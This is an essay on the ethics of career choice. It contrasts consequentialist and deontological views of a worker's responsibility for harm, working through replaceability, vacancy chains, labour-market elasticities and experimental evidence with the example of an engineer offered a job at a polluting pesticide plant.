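# Consequentialist and Deontological Accounts of Responsibility for One's Work, and How Each Handles Second-Order Effects

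## Two ways of judging a person's work

Moral philosophers judge what people do, including their paid work, in two main ways. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong only because of how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Deontology is the view that duties require or forbid some acts, even when breaking those duties would produce more good. The two views differ sharply over jobs because a job is a long series of acts, and many of its results depend on how colleagues, employers, customers and rivals respond.

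In an invented case, a pesticide plant offers an engineer a job. Run-off from the plant sickens people in a village downstream. If she takes the job, she will cause 10 illnesses a year. If she refuses, the company will hire the next candidate, who would cause 12. Should she take it, and if she does, what is she responsible for?

Philosophers have long written about work. Cholbi (2023), in *Philosophical approaches to work and labor*, goes back to Plato's *Republic*, where inborn ability determines which of three classes a citizen works in. Philosophers have written much less about which job a person ought to take. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, which reached print in 2014, remarked that "very little philosophical work has been done on the ethics of career choice". A footnote lists the exceptions, including an early essay by Karl Marx, a 1984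 article by Norman Care and a small dispute over whether some professionals ought to retire at once.

The remark still holds, though less firmly than it did. Cholbi (2020), in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, still counted Care among the few philosophers to have dealt with the matter, and du Buisson (2022), in *How Should Career Choice Ethics Address Ignorance-Related Harms?*, repeated MacAskill's complaint. Among newer work, *'But it's your job!'* (2022) concerns the duties that come with an occupation and the conflict when those duties overburden workers on whom other people depend. Schultz (2025), in *Moral Decision-Making for a Job Search*, proposed tests for identifying legal jobs that nobody should take. Pummer, in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, compares a career in medicine with one in music, but only to illustrate an argument about when people may decline to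 help. One online index shows more than 4,400 downloads of Cholbi's 2020 chapter but only one later work that cites it, Pummer's, though such indexes miss a good deal. Even so, the literature seems small despite some growth, and people who argue about jobs still take most of their conceptual tools from cases about bombers, drowning children and runaway trolleys.

### Answerable for a difference

Act consequentialism, the plainest form of the theory, judges an act by comparing it with the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the classic statement that an act is right if and only if the total good it would produce for everyone, minus the total bad, is higher than for any other act open to the person at that moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a consequence is what happens if a person does the act rather than one of the alternatives,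 not just whatever comes after it. So a consequentialist who calls the engineer responsible means that she is answerable for the difference between the world with her in the post and the world without her, where an illness counts the same whether she or the next candidate causes it.

Consequentialists disagree about which consequences count. Some count what actually happens. In the Stanford entry's example, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. This view implies that Alice acted wrongly, which many people find absurd. Others count expected consequences, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Buying the ticket still has good expected consequences because a fatal crash was so unlikely.

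Judging work by its expected consequences leaves open whose expectations matter. A father might feed his children a rotten hamburger without noticing the rot. If only the consequences he foresaw count, he does nothing wrong. If foreseeable consequences count, he does something wrong, because he could easily have looked. Much the same is true of an engineer who never asks where the plant's drain leads.

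Most consequentialists offer the theory as a standard for right acts and leave open how people should choose them. It therefore doesn't require anyone to calculate the consequences before accepting a job offer. Similarly, total return is the standard of a good investment, but a sensible investor may buy an index fund without estimating the return on each stock.

The standard is still demanding, because it requires the best job and not just a decent one. Cholbi calls this the maximalist view and objects to it with the case of Gina, a biochemist who must choose between laboratory research she would enjoy and a lobbying job that could win approval for a drug that prolongs the lives of hundreds of newborns a year. On the maximalist view, she must take the lobbying job, and later the next job like it. Cholbi thinks she owes only her fair share of the effort to improve the world, meaning the part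 that would fall to her if everyone else did theirs. In Cholbi's words, people are "responsible to the world but not for the world". Cholbi also points out that several of Gina's classmates could do the lobbying. A consequentialist can accept this second point and keep the maximalist standard, because Gina would make little difference in a job that others would do equally well.

### Answerable for a duty

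Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a sixth, healthy patient whose organs would save them all. If nobody would ever find out, simple consequentialism recommends killing the sixth. Most people recoil at this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists the ability to explain such reactions as one of deontology's strengths. Deontologists would say the surgeon is under a constraint, a duty not to do a certain thing oneself, even to prevent others from doing more of it.

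Agent-centred deontologists explain constraints by saying that each of us must above all avoid doing wrong ourselves. Patient-centred deontologists appeal instead to the right of the person affected not to be used for others' purposes without her consent. On both accounts, unlike on a consequentialist one, the engineer is responsible in the sense that she must answer for breaking a duty, often one she owed to a particular person. A villager who falls ill may have a complaint that the engineer cannot answer by pointing to two other villagers who stayed well.

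Deontologists need not ignore results. MacAskill argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration, and few deontologists would disagree. They also cannot sensibly defend a duty never to affect anyone for the worse. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rejects "do no harm" as a rule for choosing careers because every career has some negative impact. That is true, but it counts only against a very crude duty. Deontologists usually refine the duty by asking how a person is connected to the harm, and they rely mainly on two distinctions.

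### Doing, allowing and intending

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels devised a pair of cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Smith does harm and Jones allows it. Rachels thought Smith no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Consequentialists accept this conclusion, but almost all their opponents reject it. Warren Quinn replied in 1989 that when there is some reason to cause a harm, doing it requires a much stronger justification than allowing it. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so their cases cannot show this difference.

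Another case in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, by Frances Howard-Snyder, bears more closely on job offers. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still plainly killed the victim, because having a possible replacement does not turn doing harm into allowing it. Likewise, if the engineer's own decisions send poison downstream, she does harm, however many other candidates wanted her job.

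Double effect is a doctrine about intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the standard illustration, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bombing but permit the tactical bombing, because only the terror bomber's plan depends on the civilians dying.

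The engineer is closer to the tactical bomber. Nobody at the plant needs the villagers to fall ill, and the business would run just as well if the village were empty. Harm is not excused just because it is a side effect, though people often assume it is. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor only means to relieve the pain. The good end has to be important enough to offset the harm, and the person has to look for less harmful ways of reaching it. So the engineer would need to know what the pesticide does for the people who use it, and whether a filter could keep the run-off out of the river.

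### Wrong acts and blame

Calling someone "responsible" can mean that she should have acted otherwise or that she deserves blame, and the word often blurs the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, consequentialists who judge by actual results call Alice's bus ticket a case of "blameless wrongdoing", because she did the wrong thing from good motives and could not have known.

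Quinn, writing from the deontological side, distinguished how easily a right can be overridden from how blameworthy it is to violate it. You have a right that the police not enter your home without permission, and a similar right against ordinary citizens. Your right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a citizen. On Quinn's view, blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

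Suppose the engineer takes the post because she believes a convincing but false report that the pollution has stopped. She still makes people ill, but it is hard to blame her. Now suppose instead that she wants the salary and cares nothing for the village, but causes fewer illnesses than the next candidate would have. A consequentialist may have to say that she chose rightly, but can still think badly of her.

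### Direct and second-order effects

The engineer's work itself causes the 10 illnesses, so they are a direct effect. A second-order effect occurs when her choice affects people by changing what other people, markets or institutions do.

The most direct such effect comes from the replacement worker, who does the job better or worse than she would have. Her choice can also affect the labour market. Schultz argues that as fewer people are willing to do a job, its wages have to rise until someone accepts or the employer gives up. Whoever accepts may also leave a vacancy elsewhere. Friends and former classmates may copy her choice or react against it. The plant's run-off may mix with waste from many other plants and add to a harm to which each contributes only a little. Each of these changes leads to others, further into the future than anyone can foresee.

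Consequentialists traditionally count every outcome that would not have happened without the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a narrower alternative, using the example of someone who gives a friend a set of steak knives. The pattern on the knives reminds the friend of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people, and the law, would attribute the death to the stabbing rather than the gift, because the friend's voluntary act came in between. A consequentialist could adopt this legal idea of proximate cause and exclude whatever comes about through other people's voluntary acts. Philosophers seem never to have developed the proposal, but it would drastically change how consequentialists judge jobs. The next candidate's 12 illnesses come about through that candidate's own voluntary work, so they would no longer count. The comparison would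 then be 10 illnesses if the engineer accepts the job and none if she refuses.

### The first verdicts on the engineer

On the usual way of counting, a consequentialist tells the engineer to take the post, because 12 people a year fall ill if she refuses and 10 if she accepts. A deontologist's first answer is that she should refuse. If she took the post, she would harm 10 people who never agreed to it, whereas if she refused, she would at most allow harm that somebody else does. Refusing would keep her from doing harm herself, but two more people would fall ill each year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology acknowledges that many critics find such concern with one's own agency narcissistic.

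Neither verdict is complete. The consequentialist has counted only the illnesses around one plant, not the good the engineer might do in another job or what the next candidate would do elsewhere. The deontologist hasn't said to whom the engineer owes her duty, or whether she does the harm herself or contributes to a harm the company does. The doctrine of double effect might reverse the deontologist's answer if the pesticide does enough good and no cleaner method exists. It may also matter that her refusal gives the work to someone worse. Bernard Williams raised this difficulty with the example of George, a chemist whose refusal of a job at a chemical weapons factory would let a more zealous man take it.

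MacAskill also distinguishes careers in which a worker leaves nobody worse off than her replacement would have from careers in which she changes who suffers. Suppose the 10 villagers who fall ill under the engineer would also have fallen ill under the next candidate. Then she makes nobody worse off and spares two, and any villager who understood the situation would have reason to want her in the post. But if she runs the process differently and the run-off reaches other wells, some people fall ill who would have stayed healthy had she refused. MacAskill thinks she could still be right to accept, much as a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. A deontologist may well find this second case harder than the first. A consequentialist who adds up illnesses sees no difference between them, since in both cases 10 people fall ill if she accepts and 12 if she refuses.

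Both verdicts also assume that the figure of 12 is accurate. It is the engineer's forecast of how a stranger will do a job, which she has to make before she answers the offer.

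## What changes when one worker takes or refuses a job

The engineer's forecast of 12 illnesses assumes that the plant has one post and that the next candidate on the list gets it if she turns it down. Consequentialists who write about careers started from this assumption and then found it too simple. With ordinary numbers, the corrections reverse their advice to her.

### The next candidate

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work, with the same results, if one worker refused it. *Replaceability* (Kaufman, 2012) gives the example of a surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, or about 4,000 in her career. If she tires of the job and retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital hires someone, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so patients she would have saved.

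MacAskill calculates the difference a worker makes by comparing her results with those of her likely replacement. In his example, Sophie, a doctor working for a charity in a developing country, saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she had declined hers, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who might have saved nine. Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week by taking the job. For the engineer, the same calculation is 12 illnesses minus 10, so she prevents two a year by taking the job.

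Partly on these grounds, MacAskill thinks Sophie would do more good outside the charity. She could earn $150,000 a year in a lucrative career, live on the $50,000 that the charity would have paid her, and donate the rest, which would pay for two charity workers. If she didn't take the lucrative job, whoever got it instead would probably donate very little.

MacAskill draws two conclusions about what a person has most altruistic reason to do, not what she is obliged to do. The Weak Claim is that it is typically better to pursue a well-paid, "morally innocuous" career and donate than to work for a charity. A career is innocuous if there is no strong non-consequentialist reason against it, and MacAskill's examples include actuarial work and flying planes. The Strong Claim is that it is often better to donate from a higher-paid but morally controversial career, such as petrochemicals, arms or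 some kinds of finance, than from a lower-paid innocuous one.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. He assumes that she can fund two charity workers, that they work for a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. The first two assumptions give a factor of 20, and the third doubles it.

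Replaceability only doubles this estimate, which would still be 20 if nobody would have replaced her at the charity. Most of the estimate comes from the tenfold gap between charities. MacAskill considers that gap conservative because the best health programmes in poor countries produce 60 times as much benefit per dollar as the median one. Including it is fair if she would otherwise have joined a middling charity. If she could have got a job at one of the best, the gap disappears and the estimate falls from 40 to four.

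The Strong Claim depends much more on replaceability. If Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer, her work adds to climate change, but MacAskill's main reason for not counting this against her is that somebody else would have done the job and emitted at least as much. He concedes in a footnote that replacement can be much more complex, but sets the complications aside because they "do not affect the basic philosophical point". Even if he is right about that, they affect whether Sophie's taking the job increases total emissions.

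The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good...*, a blog post that advises altruists to think twice about careers in finance, objects that replaceability can excuse any job, since drug dealers also have eager competitors. MacAskill rules out such "reprehensible" careers, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to pursue one and partly because it would give philanthropy a bad name. The post answers with the example of Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, who built houses, schools and health centres and probably thought of himself as a national hero. It also points out that a banker can easily estimate how many lives her donations save but can hardly estimate the harm her trades do, so she may well judge the balance too favourably.

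Consequentialists don't have to accept the dealer's excuse, though, even without a moral limit from outside their theory. They have to count everything that happens after a refusal, and the subtraction leaves out most of it.

### The chain of vacancies

If the engineer refuses the job, the candidate who takes it may leave a vacancy elsewhere. Suppose he leaves a paint factory, where he causes five illnesses a year and his successor would cause six. The engineer's refusal then adds two illnesses at the pesticide plant and one at the paint factory. The successor leaves a vacancy too, and the chain continues until it reaches someone who had no job or a post that nobody fills. The engineer also starts a second chain by taking a job elsewhere that another applicant would have had.

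Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, named these steps in his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). According to a catalogue summary, the Simple Analysis compares a worker only with her immediate replacement. Todd criticises it because of the Iteration Effect, in which each replacement leaves a gap for someone else to fill. He replaces it with a Sophisticated Analysis, which adds up the changes at every step in the chain.

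Todd also defends a Dominance Thesis, according to which the job-related consequences of a career decision typically determine which option is ethically preferable. Todd acknowledges other considerations, including constraints, but argues that the consequences are often large enough to outweigh them. That is plausible for someone choosing between saving hundreds of lives and saving none, but much less plausible for the engineer, whose choice makes a difference of two or three illnesses a year, and that estimate now depends on the careers of several strangers.

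*The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours post, mentions the chain in connection with investment banking but largely dismisses it. It argues that banking is so competitive that each person in the chain is nearly as good as the last, so all the effects are small. This would be reassuring if the number of jobs were fixed, but a refusal can also change how many jobs there are.

Christiano (2013), in a blog post also called *Replaceability*, works through the problem in stages, each meant to be less naive than the last. At the second stage, the reasoning is that a substitute will do the job anyway, so only the salary matters. At the third, an extra applicant slightly lowers the wage for the job, which slightly increases how much of the job gets done. The size of the increase depends on supply and demand, and Christiano expects it to be small in most industries because people move to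 other work when pay falls.

Each displaced worker displaces another, and nobody can identify everyone in the chain, so Christiano looks at where the whole economy settles. If labour markets were efficient and workers cared only about money, an extra worker would have the same effect whichever job she took, as if she had taken the job that paid her best. Her choice makes a difference only because people also care about things other than pay. When the engineer lets the villagers' health influence her choice, she slightly changes the mix of values in the labour force, and therefore which jobs employers can afford to fill.

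Christiano presented this analysis with doubts about whether its later stages were reasonable, and invited economists to improve on them. One weakness is that workers in an efficient labour market go where employers will pay most for them, and the plant does not pay for the illnesses downstream. The number of people who get sick might therefore depend on whether the pesticide trade or the paint trade loses a worker, even if total output is the same either way.

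### A third of a post

The supply and demand model from introductory economics can make the third stage exact. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses it to work out how many jobs come into existence when one more person joins a trade. The engineer's question is how many jobs disappear when one person withdraws from a trade.

The model needs two quantities. The elasticity of labour supply, Es, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when the wage rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand, Ed, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want falls when the wage rises by 1%. (Economists usually give demand elasticities a minus sign, but only the size matters here.)

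Suppose the trade employs L people and the engineer withdraws. Employers are now one worker short at the old wage, so they bid the wage up by some tiny proportion r. The higher wage brings in Es × L × r workers from elsewhere. It also leads employers to do without Ed × L × r workers. Together these two responses have to make up for the one missing person:

Es × L × r + Ed × L × r = 1

It follows that L × r equals 1/(Es + Ed), and that employment in the trade falls by

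Ed/(Es + Ed).

If the elasticity of demand for workers (Ed) is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply (Es) is 1, one worker's refusal reduces employment by Ed/(Ed + Es) = 0.5/1.5, or a third of a job. Other workers fill the remaining two thirds. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, uses the same ratio to work out how applicants and firms share the gains when one more person applies.

The third of an engineer is an average over many possible situations. In most of them her refusal probably has no visible effect, because an employer who loses one applicant doesn't redo its budget. But sometimes her refusal makes a firm give up on a vacancy. 80,000 Hours suggests thinking about a thousand workers instead of one. If a thousand extra applicants would lead employers to create several hundred jobs, then each applicant creates a fraction of a job in expectation, even if 999 of them make no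 observable difference.

### The plant again

If another engineer simply replaces her when she refuses, the villagers suffer 12 illnesses a year, compared with 10 if she accepts. With the market effect included, refusing leaves only two thirds of a post's worth of pollution, which causes eight illnesses. Taking the job to spare the villagers two illnesses a year therefore adds two instead, so a consequentialist who had advised her to accept would now advise her to refuse.

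Accepting and refusing lead to the same number of illnesses when refusing reduces employment by one sixth of a job, because five sixths of 12 is 10. This happens when supply is exactly five times as elastic as demand. In a comment on Kuhn's post, Todd estimated that one entrant adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs in an ordinary market. If the same range holds for withdrawals, refusing leaves between 2.4 and 9.6 illnesses, which is fewer than the 10 from accepting, though only slightly fewer at the top of the range.

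If the market effect stays at a third of a post, the engineer does good by keeping the next candidate out only if he would cause more than 15 illnesses a year (1.5 times as many as she would cause).

These sums count 12 illnesses prevented for each post lost, wherever in the trade it is lost. But the lost third of a post need not be at this plant. The company may well hire the next candidate, so that this village gets 12 illnesses instead of 10 while a plant in another valley gives up on a vacancy. The total then falls even though the people the engineer was worried about are worse off. The sums also depend on pollution falling in proportion to employment. It falls by less if the remaining staff work overtime or the company replaces the missing engineer with a machine. Any good the pesticide does for farmers is also left out.

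They also leave out what everybody would do instead. Suppose the engineer would otherwise join a waterworks, where each engineer prevents three illnesses a year and the same elasticities hold. Her arrival adds a third of a post and prevents one illness. If the people who move into pesticides also come from waterworks, two thirds of a worker leaves, waterworks employment falls by two ninths of a post, and two thirds of an illness is no longer prevented. Refusing then prevents two and a third illnesses instead of two. If her alternative were more useful, taking it could easily matter more than turning down the pesticide job.

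When someone takes a job, the worker they displace won't necessarily do anything useful instead. A reader of the Uehiro Centre's post pointed out that if an altruist takes a hit man's job, the hit man will not take the altruist's place at GiveWell, which recommends charities.

The same correction raises the estimate of Sophie's impact. The 80,000 Hours analysis suggests that an extra charity worker adds between half a job and a whole one, because people who want to work for charities don't leave in large numbers when pay dips. If the figure is 0.6, for example, and Sophie declines, other doctors fill 0.4 of a post and save 3.6 lives a week. She therefore saves an additional 6.4 lives a week by taking the job, rather than the one that simple replacement implies. Simple replacement understates the benefits of good jobs and the harms of bad ones for the same reason.

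It also overstates the donor's effect. In this model, paying for a new post raises employment by Es/(Es + Ed), which is one minus the worker's share. If Sophie adds 0.6 of a post by working, she adds only 0.4 by funding one, and the rest of the effect is to bid up wages and draw people away from other charities. When these figures are put into MacAskill's estimate, with the tenfold gap in cost-effectiveness unchanged, two funded posts become 0.8 of a post and her own contribution becomes 64% of the good the job does. Donating then does about 12 times as much good as working, down from 40, and its advantage is still large because of the tenfold gap.

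### Capped trades and empty posts

In some trades the formula doesn't apply. Britain has a roughly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers, and more qualified applicants than places, so if one applicant withdraws, another takes the place. 80,000 Hours cites Kleiner and Krueger's finding that 29% of American workers needed a government licence for their job in 2006, and that licence holders earned about 15% more, a sign that licences keep people out. A binding minimum wage has a similar effect, because more people already want the work than employers want to hire. In such trades the assumption of simple replacement is correct, and the engineer should go back to comparing 10 with 12.

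At the other extreme, a refusal can leave the post empty. Kuhn argues that some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, hire everyone who meets their standard and would hire more if they could find them. When a qualified person turns down such a firm, it has one fewer employee. Christiano, replying in the comments, doubts that this makes a worker irreplaceable. If people leave finance, he argues, firms will gradually lower their standards until others get in. This seems right over a decade or so but much less relevant to the next year.

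Todd, who once proposed the Dominance Thesis, has moved towards Kuhn's side. In *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), he says that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often can't find a suitable substitute and leaves it unfilled. If that is true of the pesticide plant, taking the job leads to 10 illnesses and refusing it leads to none.

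So the engineer needs to know how easily the employer could fill the job without her. Strong competition from other licensed engineers favours accepting, while a vacancy that has been open for a year favours refusing. She can ask how long the job has been open.

### How well economists know the elasticities

For most occupations, nobody has measured the two numbers in the formula. To trace out a demand curve, an economist needs an event that changes the supply of workers and nothing else, and such events are rare. Researchers have measured supply more often, but their results vary widely. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate of 1.4 for teachers at individual Norwegian schools. For nurses at individual American hospitals, Sullivan estimated between 1.3 and 3.8 in 1989, while Staiger and colleagues estimated 0.1 in 2010.

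The table below shows what these supply elasticities would mean for the pesticide plant if the elasticity of demand were 0.5. If the worker accepts the job, there are 10 illnesses in every case.

| Supply elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Part of a post lost if she refuses | Illnesses if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nurses, Staiger and colleagues | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | The worked example | 0.33 | 8.0 |
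| 1.3 | Nurses, Sullivan's low figure | 0.28 | 8.7 |
| 1.4 | Norwegian teachers | 0.26 | 8.8 |
| 2.5 | Break-even | 0.17 | 10.0 |
| 3.8 | Nurses, Sullivan's high figure | 0.12 | 10.6 |

Sullivan's range alone is wide enough to support either verdict. The engineer also needs to know how readily people enter or leave a whole trade, while these figures measure how readily they come to work for one school or hospital. A nurse who changes hospitals hasn't joined or left nursing. Supply to a whole trade ought to be less elastic than supply to one employer, which favours refusing.

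Estimates for the labour market as a whole are lower, between 0.13 and 0.45. Economists usually get them from how employment responds to tax reforms, so they reflect the choice between working and not working. An engineer can switch between pesticides and paint much more easily than a person can move in or out of work, so the figure for a single trade is probably higher.

Less is known about demand. Hall argued in 1991 that it is quite elastic, because firms can replace labour with other things when wages rise. According to the 80,000 Hours analysis, it is probably less elastic where the work depends on specialised knowledge, as an engineer's does. I doubt anyone can say with confidence whether the pesticide trade falls above or below one sixth, although most of the plausible combinations favour refusing.

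### Who takes the work, and what it pays

Evidence about pay can at least show whether workers' scruples affect labour markets. Adam Smith thought they did. In 1776 he attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers partly to the discredit of performing for money, and predicted that their pay would fall if the public stopped looking down on them. MacAskill makes a similar assumption when explaining why morally controversial careers often pay well.

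The economist Robert Frank tested the idea in 1996 in *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, using the salaries of recent Cornell University graduates. Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006) report in *The price of morals* that Frank found the moral satisfaction of a job explained more of the differences in pay than either gender or education and experience did. They were not sure that new graduates had had time to weigh pay against moral satisfaction, so they repeated the test with 440 business economists who had answered a professional association's salary survey in 1998.

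Students rated universities, non-profit research and publishing as the most morally satisfying of the sectors in which these economists worked, and pay was higher in the other sectors. Economists at for-profit employers earned about $105,000 on average, compared with $77,000 at non-profit employers, including government. After a statistical correction for the kind of person who chooses each sector, the estimated gap grew from 38% to almost 150%, which is hard to believe and suggests that the correction is fragile. University economists also get long holidays and considerable freedom, so not all of the gap is pay given up for morally satisfying work.

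Experiments avoid this problem by changing only what workers know about an employer. In *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people through two online labour marketplaces, once for a fictitious company and once for a real start-up, and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. According to Columbia Business School, workers in one experiment who learned about it asked for 44% less pay for the same position. A review by Nyborg (2014), *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, concludes that firms with a responsible reputation pay less and, in laboratory experiments, attract more cooperative people.

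People may be willing to give up money to work for a good employer but not to avoid a bad one. The most direct evidence on avoiding bad employers comes from *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024), which matched ratings by people in Switzerland of how immoral various industries were to wages in the national labour force survey from 2010 to 2016. When the researchers picked the industries and students rated them, wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality. To avoid favouring industries that suited their hypothesis, the researchers then had assistants who didn't know the research question pick a second set. For that set, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using those of a broadly representative sample.

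These figures account for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other factors, but tobacco wholesalers and arms makers may differ from other employers in ways the survey doesn't record. So Schneider and colleagues also created labour markets in a laboratory, where they could make the same job harmful or harmless.

In the first experiment, 240 participants competed in groups of six for work as advisers. An adviser told a client which of ten options to choose. Nine options gave the client money and paid for a child's malaria treatment, and one gave the client nothing and took a treatment away. Advisers had to recommend one of the good options in the harmless version, but in the harmful version they had to recommend the bad one and write that it would save the most children.

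Before the market opened, the researchers sorted participants by whether they lied for money in a separate game. In the harmful markets, those who had lied asked for work 91% of the time, and the rest 62%. In the harmless markets, almost everyone asked for work. The harmful job paid 1.5 to 3 Swiss francs more per round than the harmless job, whose wage settled at about 2.90 francs. The harmless markets eventually filled six jobs a round, while the harmful ones filled fewer than four on average.

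Refusing did some good here, because a client who got no advice had a nine in ten chance of picking a good option. But the researchers chose the demand curve, so the engineer cannot learn much about pesticides from the size of the drop. Their second experiment removed the effect on employment by fixing the number of harmful jobs at four and having computer-simulated workers do them if the human participants demanded too much money.

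The researchers divided 354 participants among markets for harmful, beneficial and neutral versions of a job. The harmful version paid people to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which was very unpopular with participants. Whoever took the job could give up 0.20 francs to move a smaller donation. This put participants in almost exactly the engineer's position under simple replacement. Someone who cared only about results had a reason to want the job, because she could do it less harmfully than the next person.

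The more honest participants mostly did not reason this way. They asked for the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the others, and were about 21 percentage points less likely to end up doing it. The harmful job again paid more, roughly half a franc above the predicted wage of half a franc. When the same kind of job benefited the gun-safety charity instead, the two types behaved alike and the job paid no premium.

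So a wage premium is not evidence that refusals reduce harm. Both experiments produced a premium, but only the first reduced the number of people doing the harmful work. A consequentialist who sees high pay in the arms industry can infer that some people are staying away, but she still needs to know whether their absence has made the industry smaller.

The experiment supports the engineer's suspicion that the next candidate would be worse. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, the more honest workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and the others 16%. At those rates, the less honest workers in the harmful job moved about 9% more money in the wrong direction, far below the 50% that the engineer would need if her refusal removed a third of a post. Schneider and colleagues were surprised to find that workers paid for the better outcome about twice as often in the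 harmful job as in the beneficial one. Higher wages seem to explain part of this, since people with more money can more easily afford to pay for the better outcome.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that their participants disliked being personally involved in immoral work, whatever its consequences. This dislike may not have been a matter of principle, since the computer showed everyone's photograph next to their record of employment and some may have been embarrassed. But one participant objected so strongly to the experiment that he or she gave up substantial earnings and left, knowing that leaving would make no difference to the final donations. The researchers replaced this person with an assistant, whom they told to refuse the gun jobs in every round.

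## How one job choice changes what other people do

The engineer's choice affects other people through its example as well as through vacancies and wages. A classmate who hears that she turned the plant down for the villagers' sake may hesitate to apply there, and one who hears that she accepted may decide that the place can't be so bad. The work may also change her. Consequentialists have to count these effects, and they have often relied on them to avoid concluding that people like her should take jobs that most of us think they should refuse.

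### Williams on remoter effects

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams argues that a utilitarian (a consequentialist who measures good by well-being) must tell George to take the chemical weapons job. He then asks whether "two kinds of remoter effect" could change the answer. These are the psychological effect on George and the precedent effect, which is whatever other people do because they have seen what George did.

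Williams objects that claims about remote effects are usually very uncertain. He suspects that utilitarians accept them only when they lead to the respectable answer, on thin evidence that nobody would accept for an unconventional one. His example is the "standard fantasy" that one lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth.

If George takes the job and guilt makes him miserable for years, could his misery outweigh the good he does by keeping a more zealous chemist out? Williams replies that George feels guilty because he thinks he did wrong. If taking the job was the better choice before counting his guilt, then he did nothing wrong by utilitarian standards, and his guilt is mistaken. A utilitarian might still count it, since even mistaken misery hurts, but it is only one man's misery, and giving it much weight would encourage such guilt.

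Williams then argues that a strict utilitarian should give such feelings no weight. He imagines a society in which most people can't bear the sight of a small racial minority that does them no harm. If all discomfort counts and the majority is prejudiced enough, removing the minority may increase total utility. Utilitarians could avoid this conclusion by ignoring any discomfort that people feel only because of views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. They would then have to ignore George's guilt too.

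This is a good argument against counting guilt as a pain, but a much weaker one for letting utilitarians ignore what guilt, or habit, makes people do. Williams himself lets them count the nasty behaviour that prejudice causes. If weapons work makes George a careless chemist or a bad father, his colleagues and children suffer, and their suffering has nothing to do with irrational views.

Bernard Williams takes seriously the precedent effect, which is people's tendency to think they may do what someone else has already done, especially if the act was public and the person had some standing. But suppose that George, the chemist in his example, would do best to take the job, except that this would encourage others to take jobs they ought to refuse. If their circumstances are just like his, taking the job is also the best thing for them to do, and the encouragement does no harm. If their circumstances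 differ in a relevant way, they are confused to treat his choice as a precedent.

Williams accepts that the effect can be real, because people are often confused in this way. But he argues that utilitarians must be realistic about who would be influenced, and he expects that George's choice would influence nobody. George is not a public figure, and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about such work.

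The argument concerns good acts that set bad precedents, but a refusal may do little good alone and a lot when others refuse too. If the engineer alone refuses, the company hires someone worse, but if ten engineers refuse, it may have to install a filter before anyone will work there. A classmate who refuses because she did needn't be confused, since her refusal has made his more useful.

### Glover's side effects and spirals

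In 1975, two years after Williams, the philosopher Jonathan Glover used effects of this kind to answer the replacement excuse. His essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), discusses a scientist who is considering a job in chemical and biological weapons research and says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course handout, Glover accepts that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, so he needs to show that taking the job usually does make a difference.

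If the scientist accepts the weapons research job, colleagues who respect him may think better of such research. Glover argues that a principled refusal can do good even if whoever takes the job instead will have the same effect on colleagues. If the scientist gets the job, the losing candidates will probably just complain about the shortage of posts in science. If he turns it down on moral grounds, he slightly improves the moral climate of his field. He can also campaign against weapons research, which would look hypocritical if he had joined it for subtle utilitarian reasons.

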